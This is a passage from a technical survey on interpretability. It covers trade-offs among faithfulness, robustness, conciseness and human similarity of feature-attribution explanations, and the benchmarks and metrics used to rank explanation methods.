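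Yeh and colleagues also prove two results about averaging any explanation over nearby inputs. The first is that the averaged explanation's max-sensitivity at x is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the points around x. The second concerns faithfulness:

Infidelity of the averaged explanation at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanation around x

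C₁ is small if the model's responses to alterations differ little between x and its neighbors, relative to the errors the neighbors' explanations make about x. C₂, which is never above 1, is small if some of those explanations overestimate the drop and others underestimate it, so that the errors cancel out.

If C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and averaging is sure to help. If C₁ is 0.09 instead, the factor is 1.25 and the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound is meaningful only below 0.25, where the denominator reaches zero.

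They tested smoothing on handwritten digits, small color photographs from CIFAR-10 and larger photographs from ImageNet, averaging each explanation over 200 random points. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

| Images and explanation | Max-sensitivity: original | Max-sensitivity: smoothed | Infidelity: original | Infidelity: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
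| CIFAR-10, gradient × pixel value | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient × pixel value | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing made neither score worse for any method or dataset tested. It improved faithfulness a lot on the digits but very little on ImageNet, where it mainly improved robustness. The experiment also included an explanation computed to minimize infidelity when squares of pixels are removed. On the digits, this explanation was about as robust as the smoothed methods. On CIFAR-10, it had by far the lowest infidelity (2.27) and a mid-range max-sensitivity (0.99). On ImageNet, it again had the lowest infidelity (0.04) but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). The most faithful explanation by this measure was therefore the least stable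 on only one of the three datasets.

Instability can be a sign that an explanation is unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation changes much more than the model's behavior does, its infidelity must be high at some nearby input. For f(x) = |x|, lowering x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.06 if x starts at 0.02 and by 0.10 if x starts at −0.02. The gradient explanation predicts a fall of 0.10 in the first case and a rise of 0.10 in the second. These predictions differ by 0.20 while the actual changes differ by only 0.04, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.16.

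Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model gets robust explanations "for free". For other models, they prove that smoothing the model with a kernel (a weighted average over nearby inputs) makes its explanations more robust. But they also prove that, whatever the model, SmoothGrad explanations may become less faithful as they become more robust. Experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs supported this.

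The two papers define faithfulness differently. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that with Gaussian noise and ordinary distance, Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to comparing the explanation with the gradient. The gradient is therefore perfectly faithful by that measure, and moving away from it to make the explanation more robust always reduces faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues measure how well an explanation predicts the effect of substantial changes, which the gradient often does poorly. In the |x| example, Tan and Tian's result corresponds to the column for small steps, and Yeh and colleagues' to the column for large ones.

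*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* reported, from an approximate analysis, that heatmaps become less accurate as they become more robust. It predates the paper by Tan and Tian, who describe themselves as the first to introduce this trade-off. Smoothing was harmless in the table above, but Subhash and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others in which it drastically reduced faithfulness.

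Whether a method makes explanations more faithful can depend on the metric, even within one paper. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces a smoothing method called MeTFA, which slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional metrics but significantly raised it on "robust" metrics proposed in the same paper. Good results on a metric introduced alongside the method are weak evidence that it works, although a metric that allows for noise is reasonable for users who expect noisy inputs.

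The choice of window also matters for LIME. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, averaged over all possible samples, SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME are both robust, and that they give the same explanation if they sample from the same Gaussian distribution. With a limited number of samples, LIME can still return different explanations for the same input, so the result does not contradict the poor robustness that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured.

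*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful explanations, meaning ones that accurately reflect a model's reasoning. This is an assumption, and robustness alone can't guarantee faithfulness, because a method that always gives the same explanation is perfectly robust whatever the model does. The assumption is more plausible for methods whose explanations already depend on the model, since an erratic explanation then suggests an error.

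### Conciseness and faithfulness

Allowing a longer explanation can never make the best available one less faithful, because an explanation allowed three features can still use only two. How much faithfulness a shorter explanation loses depends on the model. In the four-feature example, feature 1 accounts for 60% of the total drop, features 1 and 2 for 90%, and the first three for all of it. But if 100 features contributed 1% each, the best five-feature explanation would account for only 5%.

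Interactions between features cause a different kind of loss. Suppose a bank's model returns 1 if income is high and debt is low, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who meets both conditions, removing either one lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the separate drops do not add up to the joint one. The table shows the lowest infidelity that explanations of different lengths can reach over these three removals.

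| Explanation | Numbers to read | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Income 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Income 0.67, debt 0.67 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Income 1, debt 1, both together −1 | 3 | 0 |

Even an attribution for every feature is not fully faithful here, because it cannot show that each condition depends on the other. The third explanation shows this, but it is longer and harder to read. For this model, "high income and low debt are both required" would be clearer than any of the three, so the conflict is partly due to the limitations of attributions.

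Mathematical rules for attributions can exclude shorter explanations. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine three such rules: the attributions must add up to the difference in output from a baseline, a feature that never affects the output must get zero, and the attribution for a sum of models must be the sum of their attributions. They prove that for a linear model, the only attribution that satisfies all three multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from its baseline. If the output is 3a + b, with a = 1, b = 5 and a baseline of 0, the attributions must be 3 for a and 5 for b, so an explanation that names only b breaks the rules.

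Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for smooth nonlinear models, any attribution method that obeys the three rules and gives similar models similar attributions stays close to the gradient multiplied by the input. The bound on the difference grows with the model's curvature. They also show that requiring the attributions to add up correctly for every baseline at once leads to a contradiction. With one feature, for example, a single number cannot equal both the change in output from a baseline of 0 and the change from a baseline of 1.

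Subhash and colleagues note that faithfulness and conciseness don't conflict if the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Otherwise they describe several ways to reduce the conflict:

- Explain one prediction at a time, as LIME does. LIME's formula adds a penalty for complexity to the error of its small linear model, so a larger penalty gives a shorter and less accurate explanation.
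- Train the model so that its explanations are simpler.
- Keep the longer explanation and help people to engage with it. Buçinca and others used "cognitive forcing", interventions that push people to think about an explanation before accepting an answer.

Gilpin and others proposed judging a method along the whole curve from its most faithful explanation to its simplest. This would be fairer than comparing two methods at a single explanation length, since one might be better with three features and the other with ten.

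A length limit can also force a choice between groups of people. In the earlier example of a rule list for a loan model, overall agreement was 92% and only 2% of applicants were rural. Suppose the bank replaces one rule with another that raises agreement from 70% to 90% for rural applicants and lowers it by one point for city and town applicants. Rural applicants get much better explanations, but overall agreement falls to 91.5%. Subhash and colleagues report that Balagopalan and others found this kind of trade-off and suggested maximizing faithfulness for the group with the worst explanations.

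Papers on conciseness and faithfulness sometimes concern a different conflict. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), "complexity" means a lack of smoothness. The paper describes the loss of faithfulness from smoothing as inherent. A smooth heatmap is not necessarily concise, since it can give importance to thousands of pixels, so the paper's argument belongs with the results about smoothing and is little evidence on whether shorter explanations are less faithful.

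### Robustness and conciseness

Explanation D, which always gives all the importance to feature 4, has the lowest possible entropy and would never change under noise. Robustness and conciseness are therefore compatible on their own, but they can conflict when the explanation also has to depend on the model.

One cause is cutting an explanation down to its top features. Suppose two features have attributions of 0.51 and 0.49, and a little noise swaps them. The full explanation changes by a distance of only 0.03. If the method reports just the top feature, the explanation changes from "0.51 for the first" to "0.51 for the second", a distance of 0.72. A loan applicant would see a different reason, although the attributions had barely changed. The problem disappears if the top feature is far ahead of the rest.

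Smoothing can make an explanation either more or less concise. Yeh and colleagues' two-feature function, whose gradient jumps between (1, 0) and (0, 1), has a smoothed gradient of about (0.5, 0.5). The smoothed gradient is more robust, and it correctly predicts that raising the second feature by 4 increases the output by 2. But the entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 because the explanation now includes two features instead of one. If a feature's attributions have random signs, averaging cancels them out. For example, the average of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) is (0.5, 0), which includes only one feature. This may be why Smilkov and others found that smoothing with SmoothGrad made heatmaps visually sharper.

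Combining several explanation methods has similar effects. Tadesse and colleagues report that Bhatt and colleagues proposed this as a more reliable way to obtain a desired property. If one method's explanations change by at most 0.2 near an input and another's by at most 0.6, their average can change by at most 0.4. The average is safer than picking a method at random, but it may be less robust than the better method. It can also be less concise, since averaging an explanation that names only "income" with one that names only "debt" gives an explanation that names both.

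Subhash and colleagues say that sensitivity and complexity may also conflict, but their evidence concerns sensitivity to the training labels, which is desirable. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner heatmaps than the gradient method but hardly responds to the labels. This supports a conflict between visual clarity and faithfulness better than one between sensitivity and complexity.

### Human similarity and the other criteria

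In the four-feature example, the person marked features 2 and 3. Attributions equal to the drops (0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0) put 40% of the importance on those two features, so their Relevance Mass Accuracy is 0.40. Because attributions can't be negative and must total 1, an explanation can score higher only by giving the marked features more than their drops justify, which makes it less faithful. The size of this conflict depends on how much the features the model relies on differ from those the person marked. If the drops had been 0.05, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05, attributions equal to them would have scored 0.90 with no loss of faithfulness.

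For robustness and conciseness, Kazmierczak and colleagues found only weak correlations with people's ratings, which is too little to suggest a general rule.

People can still benefit from faithful explanations when they don't already know the model's reasons. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that showed a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied only on the image and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half the classifier used.

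| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally matches human performance. The explanations do rank in the same order on both measures, but each person did eight tasks, which gives 32 guesses per explanation. The first three explanations differ by one guess each, and people using them did no better than chance. Only the last explanation clearly helped, and it had an advantage because the researchers computed it by removing the left or right half of the picture, which is the comparison people had to make. The experiment shows that a faithful explanation of the right question is useful, but not that small differences in infidelity matter.

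### Changing the model instead of the explanation

The averaged slope of 0.2 is wrong for f(x) = |x| at x = 0.02, but it is exactly right for a smoothed version of f. Averaging the outputs of |x| over a window of 0.1 on either side of each point rounds off the corner and gives a function whose slope at 0.02 is 0.2. Yeh and colleagues note that the same holds for networks. If a model averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input, its gradient is the network's SmoothGrad explanation. That explanation is both robust and faithful when the averaged model replaces the original network.

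A more common way to change the model is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail. Yeh and colleagues prove that low curvature limits both the infidelity and the sensitivity of gradient explanations. They argue that adversarial training reduces curvature because the loss it minimizes is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for steep gradients and high curvature. This upper bound does not prove that curvature falls, since the loss can be small while the bound is large. The evidence is therefore mainly their experiment on handwritten digits.

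| Explanation | Max-sensitivity: ordinary network | Max-sensitivity: adversarially trained | Infidelity: ordinary network | Infidelity: adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × pixel value | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |

Infidelity and sensitivity improved for every method, but part of the improvement may be an effect of scale. If a network's output changes less when pixels change, every explanation has smaller errors, even one that assigns zero to every pixel. Infidelity fell by 85% for gradients and by 88% for SHAP, which does not use gradients, so smoother gradients can't account for all of the improvement. The sensitivity scores have a similar problem. Two explanations of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so a score of 2.32 implies that the researchers did not scale these explanations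 to length 1. In that case, smaller gradients alone would lower the score.

Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training also makes attributions sparser. Together with the results on the digits, this suggests that one change to the model can improve robustness, conciseness and perhaps faithfulness at once, while smoothing an explanation of the original model often improves one and worsens another.

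Other training methods target explanations more directly. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) trains models so that the ranking of the most important features stays stable under attack, and reports that the resulting explanations were about as faithful as those of other models, or more so, on three metrics. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) combines robustness training with a technique that uses explanations to guide training. It links more robust text classifiers to more faithful explanations, but presents the link as empirical and still in need of a theoretical account.

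Robust training can also make explanations more similar to those of people. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve* (2024) finds that, among models that assign diagnosis codes to medical records, adversarially robust ones give more plausible explanations. With a new attribution method, their explanations were about as plausible and faithful as those from the best supervised approach, or better. This gain in plausibility is more interesting than one from training on human explanations, which would be unsurprising.

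A more direct approach penalizes a network for relying on image regions that people consider irrelevant. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls this explanation-guided learning and tests it on images with planted shortcuts, such as a background that usually matches the label. Plausibility improved more reliably than faithfulness, which the paper measured with six explanation methods. In one test, where the background was correlated with the label at a strength of 0.95, a training objective called Sufficiency made the network more accurate on images where the shortcut no longer worked. It also made the network rely more on the foreground than the background, but faithfulness fell for all six methods.

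The network in that test seems to have improved while its explanations got worse. This can happen because faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the network it describes, and the new network may be harder to explain. Someone who looked only at the heatmaps would see more attention to the foreground and could easily conclude that the explanations had improved too. The paper also found that choosing the most robust models did not automatically give more plausible explanations.

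None of these methods can explain a decision that has already been made. If a bank refuses an applicant and then retrains its model to make its explanations simpler and more stable, the new explanations describe a different model from the one that refused her. A developer who has not yet released a model does not have this problem, and may prefer to change the model if it stays accurate enough.

### Choosing the balance directly

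Most explanation methods aim at one property and affect the others as a side effect. Tadesse and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the survey by Subhash and colleagues, instead treat the explanation as something to solve for. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations, works as follows:

1. Write each desired property as a loss, a number that is lower when the explanation is better.
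2. Give each loss a weight.
3. Find the attributions with the lowest weighted total, for all the inputs together.

The faithfulness loss is the squared distance between the explanation and the gradient. The robustness loss is the squared distance between the explanations of each pair of inputs, which is why it matters to solve for all the inputs at once. The complexity loss is the sum of the sizes of the attributions. A fourth loss, for smoothness, penalizes large differences between the attributions of similar features of one input, such as neighboring pixels.

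When f(x) = |x| and the only inputs are 0.02 and −0.02, the solution is F / (F + 4R) at 0.02 and −F / (F + 4R) at −0.02, where F and R are the weights on faithfulness and robustness. This counts the pair in both orders, as the paper's formula does.

| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on robustness | Explanations at 0.02 and −0.02 | Distance between them | Error in each slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
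| 1 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Equal weights give the same explanations as averaging over a window of 0.1, but with weights the user chooses the balance explicitly instead of through the width of a window.

Tadesse and colleagues write that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the function is linear. A perfectly faithful explanation equals the gradient everywhere and a perfectly robust one is the same everywhere, so an explanation can be both only if the gradient is constant. Even when the function is linear, the four losses may not all reach zero. For 3a + b, the faithful explanation assigns 3 to a and 1 to b, which gives a complexity loss of 4 and is not smooth if a and b count as similar features.

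They compared their method with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that also handle several properties, using functions such as cubics, sine waves and exponentials. For most functions, theirs was the only one that covered the full range of best possible trade-offs. Widening SmoothGrad's window did not always trade faithfulness for robustness:

- For the cubic function, it lowered faithfulness without affecting robustness. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over random noise adds the same constant at every x. All the explanations become wrong by that amount, but the distances between them stay the same.
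- For the exponential function, it could make both worse. The slope of eˣ is eˣ, and averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies it by 1.65 everywhere. The slopes at 0 and 1 rise from 1 and 2.72 to 1.65 and 4.48, so they are further from the truth and also further apart.

The exponential result is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' first theorem, which compares the smoothed explanation at x with the original explanation at all points around x. For an exponential, the points to the right have far more sensitive explanations, so the average sensitivity around x can be higher than the sensitivity at x. Any proof that smoothing always makes explanations more robust has to exclude such functions or define robustness differently.

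Of the two other methods, AGG searches for the best weighted average of existing explanations. It let the user choose a balance among the criteria, but the explanations being averaged limited how good the result could be. MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects explanations, to produce a collection with different trade-offs. The collection sometimes missed large parts of the range of trade-offs, and the user could not request a particular balance.

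Tadesse and colleagues also applied their method to ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. To explain images that were not available in advance, they used Gaussian process regression, which estimates a smooth function from scattered observations, in this case the gradients. As they added more reference images, the results rapidly approached those of solving for all the images together. For one photograph, they showed that the weights could adjust robustness and smoothness separately, whereas SmoothGrad affected only robustness. They list as a limitation that the method can be slow for some combinations of properties.

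"Best possible" in these comparisons depends on the chosen losses. The faithfulness loss mostly measures distance from the gradient, so it counts the averaged slope of 0.2 as a large error even for a user who wants to know about changes of 0.1. That user would need a different faithfulness loss, because no choice of weights would fix the mismatch.

The right balance also depends on what people use the explanation for. Tadesse and colleagues cite studies in which faithful explanations helped people most with checking a model against rules, robust ones with "what if" questions and smooth ones with detecting bias. They also cite a finding that detecting bias requires a more faithful explanation, even if it is less compact. The two findings about bias may both be true, since they compare faithfulness with different properties, but "detecting bias" seems too broad a task to have one ideal explanation.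 *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a way to test which properties help with a task. It varies only the sparsity and robustness of its explanations, which are always as faithful as the other requirements allow, so a difference in people's performance is easier to trace to one of those two properties.

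## Ranking explanation methods on several metrics at once

Tadesse and colleagues let a user set the balance between criteria before computing an explanation. Most people choose among existing methods instead. If one method is more concise and another is more robust, they have to decide which criterion matters more or combine the scores, commonly with a weighted average.

Raw scores can't go straight into an average. In the four-feature example, A's Lipschitz ratio is 11.3, while entropy cannot exceed 1.39, so the ratio would decide the result almost alone. The table below puts three criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

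- Conciseness is 1 − entropy / ln 4.
- Robustness is 1 − distance / 1.414, because two explanations that each divide a total importance of 1 among the features are never more than 1.414 apart.
- Human similarity is the share of attribution on the features that the person marked.

| | Conciseness | Robustness | Human similarity | Equal weights | 0.8 on conciseness | 0.8 on robustness | Correlation with drops |
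|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.85 | undefined |
| C | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.76 | −0.22 |

With equal weights, C ranks first, although its attributions correlate negatively with what the model relies on. A weight of 0.8 on conciseness and 0.1 on each of the others puts A first, and a weight of 0.8 on robustness puts B first. Someone who knew the scores in advance could therefore pick weights that put any of the three first.

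Explanation D names only the feature with no effect, but it scores even higher than C when the metrics are weighted equally. Its scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67.

If we add faithfulness as a fourth criterion with equal weight, which method wins depends on how we convert faithfulness, a correlation from −1 to 1, to the 0 to 1 scale. If we count negative correlations as 0, A beats C by 0.50 to 0.49. If we instead rescale the whole range to run from 0 to 1, C beats A by 0.59 to 0.51. Both conversions are reasonable, and few readers would notice which one the researchers had used.

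### Ranks, thresholds and undominated methods

Averaging ranks avoids the problem of differing scales. C comes second, second and first on the three criteria, for an average rank of 1.67, ahead of B (2) and A (2.33). But ranks discard the size of the differences between scores, and they depend on which other methods are included. If we add two more methods, each scoring 0.30 on conciseness, 0.90 on robustness and 0.20 on human similarity, B's average rank becomes 2.67 and C's becomes 3. B moves from second place to first, although their scores haven't changed.

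Another option is to set a minimum for each criterion. If we require at least 0.25 on all three, only C passes, and if we require 0.30, none does. A small change to an arbitrary threshold can therefore change which methods pass. A minimum makes more sense for faithfulness, because conciseness can't make up for a false explanation. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 leaves only A.

The most cautious option uses no weights and drops a method only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. It drops none of the four explanations here, since each beats every other on at least one criterion. This rule can eliminate poor methods, but it often leaves several candidates and no way to choose between them.

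### LATEC, a benchmark with 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The benchmark covers ordinary images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe the surface of an object), with three datasets and three networks for each. It produced 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. LATEC has no metrics for similarity to human explanations, partly because localization metrics need boxes around the objects.

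Metrics of the same criterion often disagreed. On images, Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output, came 2nd on Faithfulness Correlation but 16th on Pixel-Flipping. Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks on different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. For Occlusion and three other methods, this was true in only about 27% of cases. A test on three or six metrics will miss a lot of real agreement, so the metrics may also have agreed in some of the remaining 73%. For three methods, including Expected Gradients (another name for GradientShap), the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases.

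To deal with the disagreement, Klein and colleagues do the following:

1. For each metric, take a method's median score for every combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods on that metric.
3. Report the mean and median of a method's ranks within each criterion, and their standard deviation as a measure of how much the metrics disagree.

The table gives rounded average ranks on images for four of the 17 methods, where 1 is best.

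| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| LIME | 15 | 15 | 7 |

Integrated Gradients beats LIME on all three criteria, so LIME cannot rank first however the criteria are weighted. Klein and colleagues also advise against LIME for images and 3D scans, but on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions, LIME had the best average rank for faithfulness.

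None of the other three methods beats another on everything. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients because it was consistently among the best on faithfulness and robustness. But if we average the three criteria equally, Integrated Gradients does better, at about 7 against 9 (lower is better). If we average all 20 metrics instead, Expected Gradients does better, at about 7.0 against 7.8. The order changes because averaging all the metrics implicitly weights each criterion by its number of metrics, and faithfulness has eleven while complexity has only three.

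Similar metrics have the same effect within a criterion. On images, Expected Gradients ranks 9th, 7th and 6th on three robustness metrics and 1st on the other three, the relative stability metrics of Agarwal and colleagues. Those three nearly always agree. Counting them as one metric leaves Expected Gradients 1st for robustness but moves guided backpropagation from 7th to 2nd.

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, compared 14 metrics to find near-duplicates. The metrics were applied to nine explanation methods on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two metrics rank the methods in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. τ was at least 0.94 for entropy and the Gini index and at least 0.88 for average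 and maximum sensitivity, so including both metrics of either pair mostly counts the same information twice. Metrics from different categories had no significant correlation, so a method's robustness score is a poor guide to its faithfulness or conciseness.

Stassin and colleagues also scored three fake heatmaps that ignore the network: random pixels, the edges in the photograph, and a fixed blob in the center. The blob did best on maximum and average sensitivity, as expected, since it never changes. More worryingly, no faithfulness metric put all three fakes near the bottom for every network and dataset, and Pixel-Flipping ranked the random pixels quite highly on one network. Adding such fakes to a benchmark is an easy way to check whether a combined score can reward an explanation that contains nothing about the model.

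LATEC's complexity ranks can also be misleading. Klein and colleagues found the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and similar methods more focused and less noisy, yet these methods ranked as more complex than most, probably because the metrics don't depend on where the important pixels are. Expected Gradients' last place for complexity therefore counts less against it than its good robustness ranks count in its favor. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new complexity metrics or returning to user studies.

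They also found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks of the same type, whereas Stassin and colleagues found that faithfulness rankings varied enormously. LATEC averages over many metrics, which would hide some of the variation in any single one. A practitioner who plans to use only Pixel-Flipping should expect rankings to vary more, as they did for Stassin and colleagues.

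LATEC ranks 17 explanation methods only against each other. It does not establish how faithful any of them is in absolute terms, so even the best may be unfaithful.

### Metrics compared with clinical evidence

One way to decide which metrics deserve weight is to compare them with outside evidence. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) did this for brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. It applied seven metrics to eight attribution methods, on two prediction tasks and several networks, and compared the scores with three kinds of clinical evidence:

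- voxel-based morphometry, which measures differences in brain tissue point by point
- associations with the volumes of whole brain regions
- the judgments of expert radiologists

Many widely used metrics barely correlated with this evidence. Metrics also often reflected the choice of network rather than the quality of the explanation. Only one metric, which the study calls Robustness, did well throughout. It measures how similar the explanations remain when researchers retrain the network from different random starting values, not how well they withstand noise.

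This is useful for researchers studying the brain. If ten networks trained on the same scans all highlight the same region, that region probably contains information about the disease, whereas a single network may highlight a region because of chance differences in training.

The new metric is less useful for finding out what a particular network did. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different regions, and faithful explanations of them should differ, as with the retrained bank model. The metric would penalize a method for showing this difference, and it would give a perfect score to a heatmap that only traced the outline of the brain. The study measured agreement with known anatomy and with experts, which is closer to human similarity than to faithfulness.

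### Choosing settings to favor a method

Researchers can influence a ranking by changing the settings of a single metric, as well as by changing the weights. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats the choice of settings as an attack. The attacker picks a favorite method, then searches the settings used in other papers for the combination that most raises its score relative to its rivals' scores. Each setting looks normal on its own, so a reader has little reason to object.

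They tried this with the area under the Pixel-Flipping curve, using plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. The search covered only 18 combinations of three block sizes, three ways of replacing pixels (two kinds of random noise and blurring) and whether to rescale the attributions. The table shows the results on a collection of small chest X-ray images. Lower values are better.

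| Settings | LRP | Gradients | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starting point | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favor LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favor gradients | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favor Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Each method ranks first under some settings. The settings that favor LRP double its score, normally a worse result, but they worsen the other methods' scores more. Scores in different rows are not comparable, probably because smaller blocks mean more steps under the curve. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) excluded the same X-ray collection from its comparison because the metrics varied too much.

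The attack had less effect on ImageNet. Gradients ranked first there under all the chosen settings, although their lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.79 points to 0.45. Wickstrøm and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet photographs, so a 0.45-point gap probably means little.

One proposal is to rank the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and average the ranks, so that an attacker gains nothing by choosing one combination. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41, where lower is better. With three methods, one that came first, second and third equally often would score 0.33, so LRP and Kernel SHAP did only slightly better than that. Averaging removed most of the room for manipulation, but no method clearly won.

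Someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice could make the problem worse. Averaging can also mix settings meant for different questions, such as replacing features with zero and adding a little noise. The average doesn't help a user who needs the answer to only one of those questions.

### AXE and the use of real inputs

Many of these settings exist because faithfulness metrics alter the input. The AXE metric avoids them by using only existing inputs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced AXE, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) developed the argument further. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently.

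AXE treats an explanation as good if the features it names are enough to predict the model's output:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for one input.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbors.
4. Repeat for every input, each time with the features that its own explanation names, and compute the share of correct predictions.

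Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with an income above $50,000, and an applicant earns $60,000. If the explanation lists income, her nearest neighbors are people who also earn about $60,000. The model approved all of them, so AXE correctly predicts approval. If the explanation lists age instead, her nearest neighbors are people of her age with varied incomes, so the prediction will often be wrong.

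Rawal and colleagues derive the method from three principles. An explanation should depend on the input, it should depend on the model, and it should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. They argue that comparing an explanation with one fixed correct answer for each input violates the second principle, because it rewards the same explanation whichever model made the prediction. Metrics that alter inputs violate the third. Such metrics can also favor particular methods, since a researcher can give SHAP or LIME a perfect score by choosing alterations that match the ones that method uses.

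The third principle matters because of an attack by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate by race or gender on real people but use a harmless decoy feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanation then attributes the model's decisions to the decoy. Rawal and colleagues recreated ten such models for lending and criminal justice, and checked whether each metric scored an explanation naming race or gender above one naming a decoy.

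| Metric | Failures in ten models |
|---|---|
| Change in output after altering the most important feature | 3 |
| Change in output after altering the least important feature | 7 |
| AXE | 0 |

For the lending model that fooled LIME, AXE gave 1.00 to explanations that named gender and 0.68 to those that named the decoy. On the metric in the first row, the decoy scored better, 0.148 to 0.032, because the model did respond to it on altered inputs. A score of 0.68 is high for an irrelevant feature, but always guessing the more common decision would probably be right about that often.

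This is good evidence that AXE can detect one kind of deception. The test favored AXE, though, because each model used only one feature and each explanation named only one. AXE would have more trouble with the bank whose records include both monthly salary and yearly income. If the model uses only salary, an explanation that names income would get almost the same AXE score, because people with similar incomes also have similar salaries. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, which a feature can do even if the model doesn't use it. A regulator looking for discrimination may want to know about such substitutes, but a developer fixing the model needs to know which feature it uses.

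So far the evidence also covers only tables with yes-or-no predictions. Finding neighbors by a handful of pixels would make little sense for photographs.

### Whether the scores predict benefit to users

A metric that nobody can manipulate is still of limited use if higher scores don't help people. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the public HotpotQA leaderboard. The systems on it answer questions using Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support the answer as their explanation. The leaderboard ranks them by joint-F1, a combined score for how well their answers and selected sentences match those that people chose.

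The researchers recruited 75 people online and showed each of them 25 questions answered by one system. Ten of the systems came from the leaderboard. The researchers made the other five as extreme cases, such as one that gave correct answers with randomly chosen sentences. Participants rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, whether it showed how the system had found the answer, and how usable the system was. The researchers also recorded how long participants took.

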